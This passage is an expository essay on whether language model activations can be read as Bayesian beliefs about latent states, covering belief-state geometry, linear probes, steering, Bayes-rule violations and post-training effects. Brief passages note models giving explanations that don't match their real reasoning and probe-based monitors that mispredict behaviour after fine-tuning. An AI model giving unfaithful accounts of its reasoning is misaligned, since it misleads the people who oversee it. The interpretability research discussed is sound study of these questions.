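Nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters treated 64 flips written out one by one as if they were between 20 and 53 flips. When the same flips were summarised as counts, the range was 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models one flip at a time and found that smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to even odds, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

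A steered prediction was even less stable. Li and colleagues steered the two models with 8 billion parameters to the prediction that a written record of flips would produce. Sixteen new flips undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. An ideal observer who has seen 48 heads in 64 flips keeps most of the old belief after 16 more flips with only four heads, lowering the probability of heads from 0.74 to 0.65.

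*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats steering as a change in the prior, which adds a constant to the log-odds that the model derives from the prompt. This description is complete when there are only two known possibilities, because the current odds determine how the observer updates on any later evidence. It is incomplete for a coin of unknown bias, where the observer also needs to know how much evidence it has seen.

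Li and colleagues suggest that the models reread the text each time to work out the amount of evidence. A steered prediction leaves them little text to reread. The steered prediction did last in Qwen3.8-27B, where three-quarters of the layers carry a recurrent state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. When models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning, they weighted 64 flips as between 58 and 67, whether the prompt listed or summarised them. The answers followed the written counts even when those were wrong.

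## The case for and against reading a language model as holding beliefs about a latent world

The tests on pretrained models found readable information about number sources, plots and known processes in the prompt, but none of them recovered an ideal belief about ordinary English. The broader claim, that we can read a large language model's activations as beliefs about a latent world, still depends on an argument with five steps:

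1. Text comes from a process with latent states. This is a theorem. Shai and colleagues point out that every distribution over token sequences has a GHMM, though the theorem doesn't say that the GHMM is small.
2. The best possible next-token prediction requires a belief over those states. This is also a theorem, which Riechers described to Filan as a corollary of Shalizi and Crutchfield's work. It concerns the information a predictor needs, and a transformer can recover that information by rereading the context.
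3. Training brings a network close to the best possible prediction. This is a toy-scale finding for small transformers on artificial data. For large models it is an extrapolation, since nobody knows the lowest possible loss on English.
4. Networks store the belief where a linear probe can read it. This is a toy-scale finding with partial support from pretrained models. No theorem predicts it, and when Filan asked why the encoding should be linear, Shai answered, "I don't have a good story".
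5. We can therefore read a large model's activations as beliefs about the world. This extrapolates from small models to large ones, and also from the states of a process that produces text to the world that the text describes.

This reading is harder to extend to large models. Shai told Filan that the smallest generator of all the text on the internet would be far larger than any model's residual stream, so a large model must compress its beliefs, and that he didn't yet know how. In 2026, he and his colleagues proposed that models do this by factoring their beliefs. The lack of space is a good reason to think that a large model can't store the joint belief linearly, but a weaker reason to think that it stores a set of cleanly separated beliefs, since a mix of useful approximations would also fit in the residual stream.

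### What proponents say the theory offers

Shai told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that much interpretability research is highly empirical, and researchers often don't know what they are looking for or whether a finding will hold elsewhere. The theory of belief states lets them calculate what structure to expect before they look. For the process with five hidden parts, for example, it gave predictions of 10 and 242 dimensions, and the network could have matched neither.

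Shai described another such prediction to Filan. Suppose a network is trained on two processes with the same latent structure, one written in the letters A and B and the other in X and Y. If the network learns that they share a structure, the two belief geometries should line up in the same subspace, and the network should predict well in contexts that mix the two alphabets, even though it never saw such contexts in training. If it learns the processes separately, the geometries might lie in perpendicular subspaces.

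Separate subspaces would also be useful in practice. Shai and colleagues write that the subspaces show which behaviours one can tune independently, "enabling rather surgical interventions". If a model kept its belief about a document's language in one subspace and its belief about the author's mood in another, one could change its belief about the mood without affecting its belief about the language. The same geometry might help explain why fine-tuning on one kind of behaviour sometimes changes others. Shai and colleagues measured the subspaces in their experiments but didn't intervene on them.

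Shai and Riechers claim that this work could help AI safety in several ways. They told Filan that networks with known belief states could serve as benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which otherwise can't be scored against a correct answer. They also said that a better account of what a capability is could improve the tests developers run on new models, and that relating a model's internal structure to everything it can output might reveal how it would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Riechers added that people argue about the probability of an AI catastrophe without agreeing on what the possible outcomes are, and that a better understanding would improve decisions even if the news were bad. He also discussed deception with Mahalingam. Some models give plausible explanations that don't match their real reasoning, and he thinks detecting this requires understanding the geometry of their activations.

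The benchmark is the most developed of these uses, since researchers have already checked sparse autoencoders against known belief geometries in small networks. The other uses are still aims. Simplex says in a progress report that training data largely determine a network's behaviour on similar data, but that its behaviour on unfamiliar data also depends on the architecture and still needs an explanation. One reader of the report asked whether such basic research might contribute more to AI capabilities than to safety.

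### Latent states come free

Every process provably has latent states, so the claim that a language model has beliefs about them could be empty. For any source of text, we can build an HMM with one latent state for each possible context. From the state for context w, the HMM emits token x with probability P(x | w) and moves to the state for the longer context wx. An observer of this HMM is always certain of its state, because the state is the text so far. Saying that a network "has a belief about the latent state" would then mean only that it has read the text, and no experiment could disprove this.

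*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* defines a belief state as any function of the context that predicts the future as well as the whole context does. This definition has the same weakness, because the whole context also satisfies it.

Proponents can reply that their experiments test a much more specific claim. When a process has a small generator, the theory predicts a particular shape in a few dimensions, which a network that only kept a record of recent tokens would not produce. For example, a description with three numbers fitted the networks trained on Bloch Walk much better than one with 64 states. Riechers also told Filan that people are mistaken to think the theory assumes an HMM produced the data. The source could be anything, and the HMM describes how a predictor's knowledge changes as it reads. This answers the complaint that English isn't an HMM, but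 it strengthens the worry that the theory is empty, because the theory then applies to every source.

For natural text, the claim has content only when someone names a small set of latent variables and predicts how a model will represent them. Jerpelea did this by adding a variable to the text. Dai and colleagues did it by putting a known HMM in the prompt. In one of their tests, a linear probe recovered the ideal belief about a three-state HMM from a pretrained model's residual stream. They then replaced the whole activation, a low-dimensional part of it, or only the part the probe reads, and each replacement steered the model's predictions. This worked both for an HMM that requires a long memory and for one in which the latest tokens are nearly enough. Nobody has proposed a comparable small model of English. Even if somebody did, other latent states could generate the same text, so a good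 fit wouldn't show that the proposed ones are real.

### Probabilities that break Bayes' rule

Another objection is that language models don't behave like Bayesian observers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities are consistent with one another, using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. For example, if exactly one of two outcomes must happen and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a pair of bets priced at those probabilities costs 1.10 but returns exactly 1.

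They also had models update their beliefs step by step. In one game, the model identified an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. In another, it ran experiments to classify invented proteins, and the researchers could compare its stated probabilities with the correct ones. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula existed, and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated probabilities that had no formula.

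Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found much larger errors in the older model Llama-3.1-70B when it played two-player poker. It gave the opponent a 17% chance of holding a very weak hand when the correct figure was 66%. Its belief updates were three to six times too large and correlated with the correct ones at only about 0.06.

A language model's errors may come mainly from its assumptions about the world rather than from how it updates them. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence. Some gave nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others relied on a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on the task that followed, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. For instance,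 if a model overestimates how reliable a witness is, applying Bayes' rule exactly will make it too confident, and a rule that updates less may give better answers. The finding counts against the assumption that training brings a large model close to optimal prediction.

Some tests look at next-token probabilities and not at stated ones. If an observer thinks the order of the data is irrelevant, its current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Take the two coins with a 0.8 and a 0.4 chance of heads. The observer starts with a prediction of 0.60, which rises to 0.67 after heads and falls to 0.50 after tails, and

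0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60

*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) argues that transformers systematically violate the martingale property of Bayesian updating, although their predictions are close to optimal on average.

One reply from proponents is that the errors shrink as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models follow Bayes' rule more closely, and reasoning nearly closes the gap in the tests by Filbry and colleagues. But when a model writes out the calculation or runs a program, its correct answer doesn't show that its activations held the correct belief beforehand.

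The other reply is that these tests measure the wrong thing. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities always gives one consistent distribution over whole texts, and Bayes' rule holds automatically within it. A violation of the martingale property shows only that the model treats the order of the data as relevant, which is sensible for ordinary text. Inconsistencies between stated probabilities arise because the model answers each question in a different context. Each answer is itself a piece of text, and people who write about probabilities often get them wrong, so a perfect predictor of human writing would sometimes state bad probabilities too.

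Inconsistent answers also don't prove that a model has no underlying belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability, and separately tests whether a model's actions match its stated beliefs.

The reply about text comes at a price. It protects the theory by making the model's belief a belief about what somebody would write.

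### The writer or the world

The latent states of a text-producing process include facts about the person writing. Ray and colleagues give the example of a Reddit thread, where readers can see who replied and what they said, but not whether the person behind the account is hungry or tired. Simplex also suggests treating the sources in a training corpus as personas, so that the tone of a prompt makes some kinds of writer more probable than others. A model that reads the start of an essay arguing that the Moon landings were faked should expect more false statements, and it can predict them well without representing them as true.

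Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and a writer tells the truth with probability 0.8 and otherwise says the opposite. After reading "The bridge is open", an ideal observer assigns probability 0.8 to the bridge being open. But the writer's next sentence is likely to give directions across the bridge whether or not it is open, so the observer needs to know only what the writer claims to predict that sentence. The 0.8 probability becomes useful if another source later reports what happened at the bridge.

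Predicting writers often requires knowledge of the world, because what they write depends on what they have seen. Othello-GPT represents the board because the legal moves depend on it. Riechers compared prediction to a fox hunting a mouse. The fox can't catch a mouse just by being able to act like one, because it has to predict what that particular mouse will do next. By the same argument, a model may need to know more to predict people than to imitate them.

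But a model needn't track the bridge if no training document records a check of any claim about it, just as it needn't track any other distinction that doesn't help it predict the training data. So a probe trained to detect true statements may learn to detect what a reliable writer would say, or what most writers say. Researchers can tell which only by testing the probe on texts where the two differ.

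### Beliefs that belong to characters

Writers also describe people who have their own beliefs, as in "Tom thinks the shop is open, but it closed an hour ago." To continue the story, a predictor must represent both what Tom thinks and whether the shop is open. In the theory, these are two parts of the latent state, and the model's own belief is the distribution η over combinations of the two. A model can therefore assign a probability of 0.99 to "Tom thinks the shop is open" without believing that the shop is open.

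The distinction is clear in the mathematics but easy to miss when reading activations. Researchers swapped activations between stories of this kind in models of three architectures. They found one mechanism that holds the value of the attributed belief and another that selects whether the answer reports the character's view or reality. The stored value is not labeled as either one. Changing it altered answers about reality as strongly as answers about the character, so finding "open" there with a probe would not show whose belief it was.

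Developers train chatbots to write as an assistant, and the network may represent what that assistant would claim to think as one more attributed belief. A test for deception would need to distinguish this attributed belief from what the network treats as true in its other computations. The experiments that recover belief geometry from Mess3 don't face this problem, because its strings of A's, B's and C's don't describe anyone who could hold a belief.

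### After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The theory concerns networks trained only to predict. Developers train most deployed models further, either on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. After this training, a model's next-token probabilities are partly a way of choosing outputs, so we can no longer use the theorem about optimal prediction to infer what the model must represent.

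Decision theory still gives a reason to expect beliefs, but an agent needs only the distinctions that affect its reward now or later. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what happens to the other distinctions. They trained small transformers on HMMs whose latent state has two parts, then trained them further with a reward that depends on only one part. They measured whether a linear probe could still read the other part, whether the model's decisions still depended on it, and how much of the activation variance it accounted for.

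Much depends on whether the training includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. With an anchor of strength β, the best possible probabilities after training are

P_new(a | context) ∝ P_old(a | context) × exp(q(a)/β)

where q(a) is the expected reward for output a. If two outputs have the same expected reward, both are multiplied by the same number. For example, suppose the pretrained model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.2. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.5, the correct answers rise to 0.62 and 0.21, still in a ratio of three to one. If the pretrained model's preference between them depended on a belief that the reward ignores, the new model has to keep using that belief.

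The trained networks behaved as this formula predicts. Supervised fine-tuning gave a different result. For ignored information that affects next-token predictions, a probe worked 98% as well as before, but the model's decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the ignored information. Reinforcement learning with an anchor reached the same reward with no loss of sensitivity. Without an anchor, the small transformers settled on one output for each rewarded class, whatever the context, although most of the information was still readable.

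Information disappeared almost completely only in a severe test that constantly shrank the weights over 50,000 training steps, and even then only for distinctions that neither the objective nor next-token prediction needed. In many other runs, the information took up far less of the variance but remained readable. When its variance had fallen two-hundredfold, a probe could still read it with an R² of 0.93, but a new output layer took as long to learn to use it as on an untrained network.

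Li and colleagues also compared three pairs of pretrained and post-trained Qwen models, using an HMM in the prompt. Post-training changed the best R² for the belief by at most 0.05. When they trained two pretrained Qwen models to choose a letter from the right class, the anchor again preserved the old preferences among equally rewarded letters. Without the anchor, those preferences became ten to twenty times stronger, whereas in the small transformers they had vanished. Li and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. They add that most current training recipes have no anchor.

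The result for supervised fine-tuning is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its beliefs. A probe fitted to the pretrained model's beliefs could still decode those beliefs correctly after the model's decisions had stopped depending on them, so the monitor would predict the model's behaviour badly. Checking for this requires intervening on the post-trained model, which Li and colleagues did only in small networks and in artificial tasks with a single decision.

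### When a model reads its own words

When a model generates text, its own outputs become part of its context. Each new token is evidence about the source for an observer, but a token the model has just sampled carries no new evidence about anything outside the model. A network trained to continue other people's text may still treat it as if it did.

In the two-coin example, if a model that has seen no flips samples "heads" and treats it as a real flip, its predicted probability of heads rises from 0.60 to 0.67. If it continues this way, it will eventually become almost certain that one particular coin is in use, even though no coin was ever flipped. It will settle on each coin in half of the runs. The model follows Bayes' rule exactly at every step, so correct updating doesn't prevent the error. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracks how language models' predicted distributions change as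 the models condition on their own outputs.

Sometimes there is no latent state for the model to have beliefs about. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the model must secretly choose an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model's probabilities can drift from one object to another without any of its answers contradicting an earlier one. A person playing the game would have a particular object in mind, and an observer's belief about it could be right or wrong. The model may have only a distribution over objects that fit the conversation so far. In that case, a probe could recover the distribution accurately without revealing a choice, because the model hasn't made one.

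Computational mechanics has tools for systems that act as well as predict. Riechers told Filan that work on transducers, which take inputs as well as producing outputs, was a preliminary step towards a theory of agents. Shai said that they hadn't yet applied it to neural networks. The experiments by Li and colleagues don't quite test a system that acts, because they never feed the model's choice back into its context. A direct test would be to train a network on a process whose latent state can be changed by the network's outputs, calculate the ideal belief after each action, and check whether the activations contain that belief and whether the next action depends on it.
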